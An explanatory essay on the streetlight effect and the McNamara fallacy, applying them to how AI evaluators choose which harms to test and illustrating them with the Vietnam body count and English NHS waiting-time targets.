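# The streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy in choosing which AI harms to evaluate

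## What are the streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching for something where it is easiest to look instead of where it is likely to be. The McNamara fallacy is the habit of deciding by what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant or non-existent. The streetlight effect is named after an old joke, and the McNamara fallacy after Robert McNamara, the United States Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. Social scientists, doctors and managers have used both ideas to criticise how organisations handle evidence. Both also apply to the newer problem of deciding which potential harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are worth testing for.

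### The joke and its history

In the familiar version, a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man replies that he lost them in the park, but he is looking under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

The joke behind the streetlight effect did not always feature a drunk. In an undated Persian story, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room of his house and looks for it in the yard, where he can see better. The earliest printed English version traced in *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013) appeared in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a police officer finds a man searching Copley Square for a two-dollar bill that he dropped on Atlantic Avenue, and nothing suggests that the man has been drinking. A 1929 Washington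 Post column, reprinted in *Shaggy Story (1929)*, has a tipsy man searching outside a brightly lit theatre. The searcher is sober in a 1932 version in the scouting magazine Boys' Life, but by 1945 a joke dictionary had the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost together. O'Toole suspects that tellers made the man drunk to explain his casual attitude to the facts. The sober versions fit the joke's later use somewhat better, because its targets have mostly been careful professionals.

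The first of those targets were philosophers. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the American philosopher Abraham Kaplan complained that his colleagues admired their tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning for their own sake, when they should have asked whether these helped anyone understand how scientists actually reason. He called this "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of behavioural science as well. George Farris soon used the phrase in the title of an MIT working paper, *The drunkard's search in behavioral science* (1968). In *Methodology for the behavioral sciences*, Kaplan (1980) paired the principle with a second failing, "the law of the instrument", in which a boy who owns a hammer soon decides that everything he meets needs hammering. The boy chooses what to do based on the tool he has, much as the drunk chooses where to look based on the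 light.

The joke is too harsh for most of the cases people apply it to, because the drunk knows where he lost his keys, while researchers seldom know where to look. Noam Chomsky has told the same joke to defend science, arguing that it has no choice but to look where the light is.

### Yankelovich's four steps

McNamara built his career on counting things that others had neglected to count. In the Second World War he belonged to Statistical Control, a Pentagon team that used data to improve military administration. According to MIT Technology Review, before the team's work the military did not know what kinds of spare aircraft parts it had, how many, or where they were, and more efficient procurement alone saved $3.6 billion in 1943. After the war, members of the team moved to the struggling Ford Motor Company, where they became known as the "Whiz Kids" and turned the business around. McNamara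 became Ford's president and then Secretary of Defense.

Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist, named the fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. He said that business and government had rightly celebrated the strengths of McNamara's method, but that it also had a characteristic weakness. People who face a complex problem full of intangibles "measure only those aspects of the problem that lend themselves to easy quantification". They leave out the rest because it is hard to measure, or because they assume it can't matter much or doesn't exist.

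According to Jono's *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich's example was research he had shared with Ford, which covered both the demographics of buyers and the meanings people attached to small cars. The assessment dropped the material on meanings and kept the demographic figures, which mattered less.

Most accounts of the fallacy begin instead with Vietnam, where American commanders used a count of enemy dead as their main measure of progress. Some say Yankelovich blamed the fallacy for the American defeat, but he is unlikely to have done so in the speech, since American troops were still in Vietnam in October 1971 and Saigon did not fall until 1975. Sketchplanations, the newsletter that published Jono's piece, also traces the name to Yankelovich's dealings with Ford and not to McNamara's conduct of the war. Sources often get the date wrong too. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, credits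 the best-known passage to a 1972 work called "Corporate Priorities", but the magazine Sales Management had printed it on 15 November 1971, a month after the speech.

That passage describes a descent in four steps. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the magazine's wording, including a verdict on each step:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "ok as far as it goes".
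2. Disregard what resists measurement, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is "suicide".

The first step is harmless and often valuable, as the spare parts show. The Law Department Management Blog's *Robert McNamara quote that pertains to benchmarks, their limitations and contributions* reproduces a commencement address in which McNamara defended this step in terms Yankelovich could have accepted. He granted that some things cannot be measured precisely, but called this "no excuse for neglecting the arduous task of carefully analyzing what can be measured".

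The error enters at the second step, where an analyst either leaves out a factor that is hard to measure or makes up a number for it. Readers can't tell a made-up number from the measured figures beside it in a table, so the number only appears to fix the omission. Yankelovich objects to arbitrary numbers, which are different from reasoned estimates given with honest ranges.

The analyst gets no new evidence between the second step and the fourth. At the second step she still knows that something is missing and could put it back. At the third she has persuaded herself that it would make little difference, and at the fourth she no longer thinks there is anything to put back. Yankelovich, in a line that Jono quotes, called it a "short, fatal step" from admitting that many intangibles will not go into a computer to saying "Let's measure what we can and forget about the intangibles." The damage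 comes from forgetting that something was left out. The word "easily" recurs through the four steps in the speech, and it matters because much of what goes unmeasured is merely expensive or slow to measure. The fallacy therefore includes leaving things out to save money or time, as well as leaving them out because they can't be measured.

### Four errors that people run together

People use "McNamara fallacy" and "streetlight effect" loosely for almost any misuse of numbers, including at least four different errors. Medical writers, for example, have invoked the McNamara fallacy to criticise cancer trials that judge a drug by how long it controls a tumour rather than by how long or how well patients live. The criticism is fair, but using a poor proxy for what matters is a different mistake from leaving it out.

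Suppose her regular customers have been drifting away and she wants to know why. She reads her online reviews because they are already on her phone. Visitors passing through wrote most of them, and the regulars who left wrote none, so she won't find the reason there even if every review is accurate. This is the streetlight effect, which means searching only where data exist.

Next she considers replacing a slow, talkative barista with a quick one. She can write down the minutes saved and the extra cups sold, but she has no figure for the pleasure regulars take in the conversation, so she leaves it out of the total. This affects her decision in the same way as valuing the conversation at zero, though she would never claim it is worth nothing. Giving unmeasured things a value of zero is the central error in the McNamara fallacy.

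The third error is mistaking a proxy for what it stands for. A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters, on the assumption that the two move together. The café's average star rating is a proxy for customer satisfaction. If the rating climbs from 4.2 to 4.6 and the owner concludes that her customers are happier, she has made this error. The review site may have started to prompt only its most enthusiastic users, in which case the rating could rise even though nobody cheated, nothing at the café changed, and customers were no happier.

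Then she ties the staff's bonus to the rating. The staff offer free cake for five stars and ask their friends to post reviews. The owner learns nothing from the friends' reviews. Jono uses fake reviews like these to illustrate Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, because people work to the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, also covers the effect on the work being measured. The more a measure counts in real decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. In this example, the service would get worse if the staff also started to neglect customers who look unlikely to post a review.

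This last error depends on how people use a measure. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, describes a police department that consults crime reports to decide where to send its cars. Using the figures for diagnosis in this way can be safe, but when managers use them to reward and punish people, the people begin to game them. In Jono's example, police officers under that pressure leave crimes unrecorded or classify them as less serious. The other three errors can occur without such pressure, even when a person is working alone.

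Each error also needs a different fix. The café owner would have to call the regulars she lost to correct the first. She could address the second by keeping the blank line in view when she decides, or by estimating a defensible range for it. She could catch the third by checking the rating against repeat visits, and stop the fourth by ending the bonus. Fixing one error does not fix the others, so ending the bonus would not tell her why her regulars left.

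### AI evaluations and the choice of what to test

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Its results inform decisions about the system's risks, such as whether to release it, restrict it or add safeguards. The evaluators may work for the company that built the system, a government institute or an independent group. They typically give the system a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or drafting a deceptive email, and score the results. Some evaluations also involve human subjects. An uplift study, for example, compares how well one group does a task with AI help and another does it without, and the difference is the estimate of what the AI contributed.

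Evaluators can't test a general-purpose AI system for every possible misuse, because people can ask it for almost anything. They therefore divide misuses into risk domains, which are classes of harm such as fraud, cyberattack or biological weapons. Each domain needs its own tasks and specialists. Testing whether a system helps with fraud requires people who know how fraudsters work, while testing whether it helps with a biological weapon requires biologists, secure handling of any answers too dangerous to publish, and sometimes a laboratory. A good result in one domain is weak evidence about another, and time that staff spend on one is time they can't spend on the rest. Evaluators have to choose which domains to test before they have the results that would show whether they chose well.

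Some of the harms on the list are amplified harms. They existed before AI, but AI makes them cheaper, larger or more frequent. The standard example is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or a colleague to obtain passwords or money. A language model can write the messages faster and in better prose. Other harms are net-new, meaning that without advanced AI, either nobody could cause them at that scale or cost, or the person causing them could not do so at all. An epidemic that one untrained person started with an AI system's guidance would be a net-new harm, even though biological weapons are old. The difference between amplified and net-new harms is a matter of degree. If one fraudster could use AI to hold a million patient, personally tailored conversations in a week, that fraud would arguably be net-new.

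Evaluators usually have much more data on amplified harms than on net-new ones. Banks and police forces were recording fraud long before chatbots existed, so an evaluator who studies phishing starts with real messages to imitate, a baseline from before AI and some figures for losses. A net-new harm leaves no record until it first happens. Some net-new harms are also tail risks, rare events so large that they can dominate the long-run total of harm. For these, we would expect a long period with no recorded cases whether or not the danger is real. An evaluator who chooses harms based on available records will therefore drift towards amplified harms without having judged them more serious.

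Critics who accuse AI evaluators of the streetlight effect claim that evaluators favour fraud and phishing over weapons scenarios that have not occurred, and that they do so because the data exist. Either claim could be false. Evaluators may spend more time on weapons than on fraud. They may also have a good reason to study fraud, such as the number of people it is hurting now. To establish that evaluators also commit the McNamara fallacy, a critic would have to show that they treat unmeasured dangers as small because nobody has measured them.

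## What went wrong with the body count in Vietnam?

The body count, the American military's running tally of enemy soldiers killed in the Vietnam War, is the stock example of the McNamara fallacy. Officers often lied about their counts, but the American command's total for enemy dead may still have been roughly right. The command also tracked far more than enemy deaths, and the generals did at least as much as McNamara to make the count matter. In the popular story, McNamara trusted only numbers, so he made enemy dead the measure of success, and officers lied to supply them.

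### Why the army counted bodies

In a conventional war, commanders can judge much of their progress from a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a doctoral dissertation that later became a book, starts with the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied commanders could track the number of troops ashore, the ground they held and the Germans they had killed or captured. South Vietnam had no front line to push forward. American and South Vietnamese troops fought both North Vietnamese regulars and the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents. The troops could clear a district, but the Viet Cong would return once the troops left.

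Washington also never allowed the army to launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. As the historian Edwin Moïse (2024), in *The War in Numbers*, explains, the military therefore pinned much of its hope on attrition. If the communists lost soldiers faster than they could replace them, their forces would shrink, and they might eventually give up. The calculation behind this is simple:

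enemy strength next month = enemy strength this month + replacements − losses

The crossover point is where communist forces' losses overtake their replacements. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made reaching it a formal goal for General William Westmoreland, who led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. They wanted him to wear down communist forces "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". Their other goals for him included increasing the share of the population living in secure areas. But Daddis finds that Westmoreland treated his mission as a sequence, with attrition before any major effort to secure the villages.

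The strategy of attrition required a figure for enemy losses, and the most direct way to get one was to count corpses. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* suggests there was no other way to know whether the crossover point was within reach.

### How the counts went wrong

After a battle, each unit reported the enemy dead it had found, and headquarters added up the reports. MACV then added an estimate of the men who had escaped the battlefield but would die of their wounds or never fight again. According to Moïse, it assumed 28 of these for every 100 known dead, and by 1967 it had raised the figure to 35. The adjustment therefore increased any error in the original reports by the same 28 or 35 percent.

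Some of those errors were honest. Soldiers in thick jungle counted the same body twice or guessed at how many men they had hit. In other cases, officers knowingly counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops or made up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that when he led a battalion in Vietnam, his superiors would radio after a battle to ask for the body count. When he said he didn't know it, they would tell him to make one up, and he would eventually say 250 to get rid of them.

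Officers who reported low body counts risked losing promotions and sometimes their commands. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts how a colonel told a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," implying that the colonel could easily be replaced.

Short tours made the pressure worse. Askonas (2017) points out in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that officers generally held field commands for only six or twelve months. Winning a district's support for the government took much longer, so a commander who worked on it would probably leave before he had anything to show his superiors. He could raise his body count within weeks by seeking out the enemy, so even an honest officer had a reason to neglect the villages.

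Operation Speedy Express shows what the pursuit of body counts could lead to. The 9th Infantry Division, commanded by Major General Julian Ewell, an enthusiast for body counts, reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Surviving fighters may have carried some weapons away, so the ratio doesn't prove that most of the dead were unarmed, but it is hard to reconcile with a count made up only of soldiers. The army promoted Ewell, though officials responsible for winning over the villages were furious that the operation had undone years of their work.

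### Kinnard's survey of the generals

The best evidence that inflated body counts were common comes from a survey of army generals. Douglas Kinnard, MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967, later retired as a brigadier general and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had commanded in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. According to Jones, in *Post-War Truth Telling*, 64 per cent completed it, or about 110 people. Kinnard published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*.

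Sixty-one per cent of those who replied said that body counts were "often inflated". Fifty-five per cent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with friendly ones, a "misleading device to estimate progress". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces some of the written comments. One general said that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts, and another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

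People sometimes overstate the main result. Kinnard himself told the Washington Post that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", but the questionnaire's phrase was "often inflated", which describes how often officers exaggerated, not by how much. More than a third of the generals did not reply, and those who did were looking back on a war that had gone badly. Still, these men had run the system and had little to gain by discrediting it, so their admissions deserve considerable weight.

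In the survey, 68 per cent of the generals also said that the war's objectives had been less clear than they might have been, or "rather fuzzy". Better counting could not have solved this problem, because a commander who does not know what he is trying to achieve can't know which figures would show that he is achieving it.

### The total may have been about right

Moïse thinks the overall figure for enemy dead was probably not far too high, even though officers often lied. More than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where no American or South Vietnamese soldier could count them. Some died of disease, some under artillery fire or bombing in places that nobody later inspected, and comrades carried others away. He judges that these uncounted dead at least roughly balanced the invented ones. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed from 1965 to 1972.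 The Vietnamese government has since given 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war, which is not obviously inconsistent with that claim, though its figures look like rough estimates too.

Askonas reaches a similar conclusion, putting the error at no more than 15 or 20 per cent, but for a different reason. He argues that most of the exaggeration came from small infantry patrols, while artillery and air strikes accounted for the largest share of the count and were assessed more cautiously. This is hard to reconcile with Moïse's point that troops could seldom inspect the places they had shelled. The two historians agree more on the total than on how the military arrived at it, which is a reason not to rely on the 15 or 20 per cent figure.

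An accurate total would also have been of limited use. If one commander invents 250 deaths and bombers kill 250 men whom nobody finds, the two errors cancel in the national figure, but the counts would still mislead a general who is comparing that commander with an honest one or deciding which tactics to repeat.

Even an accurate count would not have shown that the Americans were winning, because it did not measure who controlled a province. In Operation Attleboro, between September and November 1966, a large American force fought the Viet Cong's 9th Division north-west of Saigon. The Americans reported inflicting 1,016 casualties, and Major General William DePuy, who took charge of much of the fighting, was extremely satisfied. But Daddis recounts that the Viet Cong had stopped fighting after the first week of November and withdrawn towards their bases in Cambodia. They came back quietly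 once the Americans left, and their political organisation in the surrounding villages had survived.

The withdrawal also exposed a flaw in the crossover calculation. The Viet Cong could limit their losses by refusing to fight, and North Vietnam could send more men. American commanders underestimated these abilities and how many deaths the communists were willing to accept. Askonas considers these much larger mistakes than any error in the body count.

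### The estimates of enemy strength

To tell whether enemy forces were shrinking, MACV also needed to know their size. It had reasonable information about regular combat units, but much less about part-time guerrillas, village militias and the Viet Cong's political organisers. Its estimate for the political organisers was the kind of arbitrary number Yankelovich describes in his second step. In January 1966 its analysts put them at 39,175. According to Moïse, that figure stayed exactly the same until October 1967, and it was based on so little study that it did not deserve even to be called a guess.

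By early 1967, MACV's own intelligence staff knew that its figures for enemy strength were too low and had better ones ready. Westmoreland blocked them because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. The CIA pushed for higher numbers that summer, and even analysts' lowest defensible estimates put the total well over 400,000. MACV instead stopped counting the militias and political organisers, so its published total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October even though the enemy had not lost those people.

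MACV had better estimates and chose not to use them, mainly because they would have looked bad. This was therefore not the last step of the McNamara fallacy, in which people say that what is hard to measure does not exist. Poor measurement only made the choice easier to defend.

Pressure for low numbers soon affected the count of regular troops too. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive, their nationwide attack at the end of January 1968, MACV's records showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July, MACV was admitting there had been 93,501. Moïse thinks an honest estimate in January might have led people to take warnings of an attack more seriously.

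### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Americans did try to measure political control directly. In 1967 they introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which was meant to grade every hamlet in South Vietnam. The grades combined indicators of security (how far the government had removed Viet Cong power and influence) with indicators of social and economic conditions, such as health care, schooling and economic opportunity. The table shows what each grade meant and how many hamlets received it, from the reports that Moïse compiled.

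| Grade | Meaning | January 1967 | May 1968 | January 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Viet Cong essentially gone, government working well | 156 | 179 | 440 |
| B | Reasonably secure, some Viet Cong presence possible | 1,522 | 1,361 | 5,613 |
| C | As B, towards the weaker end | 3,022 | 3,139 | 3,121 |
| D | Significant Viet Cong presence at night | 2,347 | 2,416 | 1,471 |
| E | Viet Cong dominant at night, government weak by day | 903 | 466 | 96 |
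| VC | Open Viet Cong control | 3,880 | 4,002 | 599 |
| All graded hamlets | | 11,830 | 11,563 | 11,340 |

The grades were inflated mainly because Vietnamese and American officers could influence the ratings of areas they were responsible for, and their careers benefited when those areas seemed to improve. Officials also sometimes didn't recognise a place as a hamlet if the Viet Cong had complete control and the government had no local administration there, so they never counted it. The Americans found hundreds of missing hamlets in the months after the first report.

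Despite this, Moïse considers the HES probably more realistic than either the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. Its grades could at least show setbacks. The share of hamlets graded A, B or C fell from 45 per cent in January 1968 to 40 per cent in May, after the Tet Offensive. The true fall may have been larger, because the number of hamlets without a grade rose from 916 to 1,160 over the same months. Most of these hamlets probably had no grade because nobody had evaluated them, and evaluators presumably had the most trouble reaching the least secure places.

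By January 1970, 81 per cent of hamlets had one of the top three grades, but fewer than 4 per cent had an A. The government and its allies had chosen to spread superficial control over as many hamlets as possible before strengthening it anywhere. The population figures looked even better. Bombing and shelling had driven almost everyone out of some Viet Cong areas, so a larger share of the people still counted lived under government control, even if those who had fled were no more loyal to the government than before.

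Opinions of the system have differed since. An article in Small Wars Journal compares it with the methods the United States and its allies used in Afghanistan, and suggests it could fill a gap in current military doctrine. But the system could not have predicted who would win the war. According to The Wilson Quarterly (1983), the communists won in 1975 with a conventional armoured assault, after the Americans had left. Good information about the hamlets would not have shown whether the South Vietnamese army could stop that assault.

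### Too many numbers

The American command collected more than 180 measures, including the HES and the body count. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered air sorties, captured and lost weapons, road security and control of the population, among other things. Askonas says other systems gathered information on popular opinion. Daddis therefore rejects the claim that the army relied only on body counts. He argues that it followed McNamara's advice to measure everything measurable but "in a real sense, measured nothing", and that few people analysed the results.

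He attributes the failure to officers' inexperience in judging progress against an insurgency and to MACV's lack of a settled strategy that would have ranked the measures. The body count made some sense for battles against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but it was of little use for judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was escaping Viet Cong influence. Because MACV never decided which struggle took priority, its officers had no principled way to weigh an encouraging figure for one against a discouraging figure for the other.

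Ben Connable's RAND study, *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), criticises such systems more broadly by objecting to centralised assessment. A summary of the study in Small Wars Journal, published under the same title in 2012, says that efforts to assess counterinsurgency campaigns are "mired in an overreliance on aggregated quantitative" data. An increase in road traffic, for example, might mean safety in one district and flight from fighting in another, and an analyst who adds the two together can no longer tell them apart. On this view, a better list of measures would not have solved MACV's problem. Daddis is more hopeful about measurement in principle, since he blames the lack of a strategy to guide it.

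### How much of this was McNamara's fault?

McNamara's image as the villain owes more to one anecdote than to any other. Early in 1962, he was drawing up a list of measures for following the war and discussed it with Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, who told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara rubbed it out and sarcastically told him that he couldn't measure it.

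The usual source for this story is the opening pages of *Why Vietnam Matters*, a memoir by Rufus Phillips, who had worked under Lansdale in Vietnam. Phillips was well placed to hear the story, but his account is a recollection from Lansdale's side, published in 2008, about 46 years after the conversation. Something like it may well have happened, but the pencil and the sarcasm are less reliable because they are the sort of details people add when they retell a story.

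David Halberstam, a journalist who had covered the war, made the fuller case in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). He describes a Marine colonel explaining the local situation to McNamara in Danang in 1965, when McNamara interrupted to restate it in statistics. The colonel began giving everything in percentages, and McNamara later called him one of the finest officers he had ever met. Halberstam also reports that Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA official who briefed McNamara every week, told McNamara that most of the statistics were meaningless and was never asked to brief him again. Halberstam was hostile to McNamara and called him "a fool", but both stories concern what McNamara did in front of other people.

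McNamara did not always trust numbers. In October 1963, State Department analysts used the kind of statistics he treated as authoritative to argue that the war was going badly. According to Moïse, he was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it never happened again. He rejected the figures because they were unwelcome, much as Westmoreland would do four years later. By December 1963 he had accepted that the war was going badly, and he stopped pressing for favourable figures. Two years later, President Lyndon Johnson asked him whether it was true that no military action could guarantee victory. McNamara said it was, and that "we have been too optimistic".

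McNamara's own analysts also doubted the body count. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office under McNamara, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described their doubts in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The analysts best trained in systems analysis, the quantitative method McNamara had brought to the Pentagon, were therefore among those questioning the figures, although people often blame the body count on that method.

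The military command also had its own reasons to want the numbers. The pressure on unit commanders came from MACV, whose first commander, General Paul Harkins, kept demanding good news for months after McNamara had stopped. Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told HistoryNet that attrition, the body count and "search and destroy" missions were the holy trinity of Westmoreland's approach, and that he disliked all of them. He said he didn't know his own division's count or much care what it was, so a general could resist. Speedy Express took place after McNamara had left office, and military briefings stayed heavily statistical long after that.

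Among veterans, the Wilson Quarterly found, older officers tended to blame civilian leaders, especially McNamara, while younger ones criticised senior generals such as Westmoreland. Some writers still blame McNamara alone. Small Wars Journal's *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army* calls the crossover point one of his metrics. He did help set the attrition goal at Honolulu, and he encouraged the demand for figures. But he set that goal alongside others for protecting the population, and the generals put attrition first and judged their officers by the body count.

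### Which of the four errors was it?

The clearest error in the field was an example of Goodhart's law. Officers who knew their superiors would judge them by the body count invented deaths, counted civilians and chose missions that would produce more bodies. Askonas suggests the count would have remained a useful measure if MACV had somehow collected it in secret.

After Attleboro, DePuy was using enemy casualties as a proxy for progress, but the Viet Cong could lose a thousand men and still keep the villages. The figure did not track progress even without anyone gaming it, so secrecy would not have helped him.

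Another measure used in Vietnam produced an almost literal streetlight effect. In 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnamese coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. A Vietnamese naval officer, whose account Moïse cites, said that the patrols then concentrated on waters crowded with boats, where they could search many quickly, rather than on waters where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

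The American command is harder to accuse of the McNamara fallacy than the name suggests, because MACV also spent years grading villages. But its crossover calculation left out the communists' willingness to go on losing men and their ability to avoid battle when they chose. Nobody had a good figure for either, and Westmoreland planned as though neither would make much difference. Even if the body count had been perfect, the enemy could have postponed the crossover point.

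## What did numerical targets do to English hospitals?

The British government's targets for English hospitals in the 2000s were better chosen than the body count in Vietnam, which was a poor guide to who was winning the war. Many of the targets concerned waiting times, and a long wait can be dangerous as well as miserable. Waits fell steeply under these targets, and a careful study of the four-hour limit in emergency departments credits it with saving lives. But staff also falsified records to meet the targets, and patients at one hospital lost their sight because the hospital postponed appointments that no target covered.

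### Star ratings and the threat of dismissal

The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in the United Kingdom, largely free of charge. By 2001, long waits had been a problem for 40 years. That year the Department of Health began publishing yearly ratings, from zero to three stars, for England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the rating reduced about 50 kinds of target to a single score, giving priority to a few "key targets". By the mid-2000s, the rating system covered about 600 organisations.

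Gwyn Bevan, a management scientist, and Christopher Hood, a political scientist, called this regime "targets and terror". Managers of trusts that scored badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Trusts that scored well could earn more freedom from inspection. A unit reporting to Prime Minister Tony Blair tracked a handful of the most important targets.

Two of the key targets set time limits. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes. This goal had existed since 1996 but became a key target for star ratings only in 2002–03. Hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer patients within four hours of their arrival in accident and emergency (A&E). According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, from 2004 hospitals had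 to meet this limit for 98 per cent of patients or face a financial penalty.

### How trusts gamed the clock

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in A&E, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were coming. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached just 40 per cent of category A calls within eight minutes. By the end of 2002–03, the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent.

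Some of the improvement in ambulance response times existed only in the records. If crews drive as fast as they can and record their times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from seven minutes to eight to nine. In some trusts, the records instead had a spike at eight minutes, followed by a sudden drop. Bevan and Hood infer that staff had reclassified responses of between eight and nine minutes as within the limit. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times.

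Trusts also had discretion over which calls counted and when the clock started. The share of emergency calls they placed in category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, a range far too wide to reflect differences in how ill people were. There were strong allegations that some trusts moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, which would have produced real improvements for townspeople but longer waits for villagers.

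A study of recorded times in A&E found a peak at the four-hour mark, though a smaller one than in the ambulance data. Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, found that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency patient they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

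Bevan and Hood class all these responses as gaming, but they affected patients very differently. Changing a recorded time from 8 minutes 40 seconds to 7 minutes 59 seconds neither helped nor delayed any patient. The extra A&E staff treated people faster, but only until the measuring stopped. Holding patients in ambulances put other people in danger.

Nobody knows how common gaming was. In spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, estimates of the share of trusts that gamed ranged from 7 to 33 per cent, but the studies covered different targets and no one had audited the whole system. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may not have wanted an audit because it could have spoiled the good news.

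### England and its neighbours

The case for the targets depends largely on the English figures being mostly true. The best way to check them is to compare England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which ran their own health services without star ratings or the same threats to managers. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study from the national assessment of British university research, treats the four services as very similar except in how governments ran them, which makes the comparison a rough natural experiment.

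At the end of March 2003, the English target for planned hospital admissions was a maximum wait of 12 months. These were the shares of patients on the waiting list who had already waited longer than that:

| Country | Waiting more than 12 months, March 2003 |
|---|---|
| England | Virtually none |
| Scotland | 10% |
| Wales | 16% |
| Northern Ireland | 22% |

Since 2000, waits had fallen dramatically in England but had not generally improved in the other three countries. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes Nicholas Timmins, a historian of the NHS, who had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

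The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine English trusts had inappropriately adjusted these waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. But the English list held about a million people, so if England had had a share of long waits similar to Scotland's, about 100,000 patients would have been affected. Unless auditors missed the great majority of the cheating, most of the gap between England and its neighbours must have been real.

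Surveys of patients, who had no reason to game the figures, support a more modest improvement in A&E waits. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of patients within four hours, while only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said this had happened to them. Faulty memories are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so by patients' accounts waits were getting shorter.

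### Did the four-hour limit save lives?

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) tested whether the limit on waiting times harmed patients and found that it helped them. Harm was possible because a doctor hurrying to meet the limit might send a patient home too early, or admit someone who needed only another hour of observation.

Every English hospital had the limit, so the economists could not compare hospitals with and without it. Instead they used a "bunching" method, which relies on departures piling up just before a deadline. Without a limit, a graph of how many patients leave A&E after each length of stay should be a fairly smooth curve. With the limit, too many patients leave just before four hours and too few just after. The economists used the parts of the graph away from the limit to estimate the curve without it, then used the difference between that curve and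 the real one to estimate how much time the target had saved. They also compared patients' treatment and deaths with what they would have expected without the target.

For the patients it affected, the limit reduced time in A&E by 21 minutes and mortality by 14 per cent. That is 14 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, not 14 of every 100 patients. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which cost money and could itself have saved lives. In a 2019 version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues used differences in how ill patients were and how crowded hospitals were to argue that the shorter waits caused the fall in mortality. According to a column on the study at VoxEU, an economics site, the groups of patients whose waits fell most also had the largest reductions in mortality, whereas groups with larger increases in admissions did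 not, though this comparison does not establish cause.

The pile-up just before four hours is the kind of pattern that Bevan and Hood list as evidence of gaming. Such a spike can mean that clerks altered the records or that doctors hurried, and its shape alone is not enough to tell which. The mortality estimate helps to distinguish the two, because altering the records would not have treated anyone sooner and so should not have saved lives. If the estimate is right, many of the patients just inside the limit really did move through A&E faster.

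The estimate depends on how well the economists drew the curve for a world without the target, which nobody can observe. It also covers only emergency patients whose waits the limit affected. It leaves out any patients whose operations the hospital cancelled to free up staff for A&E, and any on wards that the extra admissions made more crowded. The net effect on everyone the hospital served could therefore be smaller than 14 per cent suggests.

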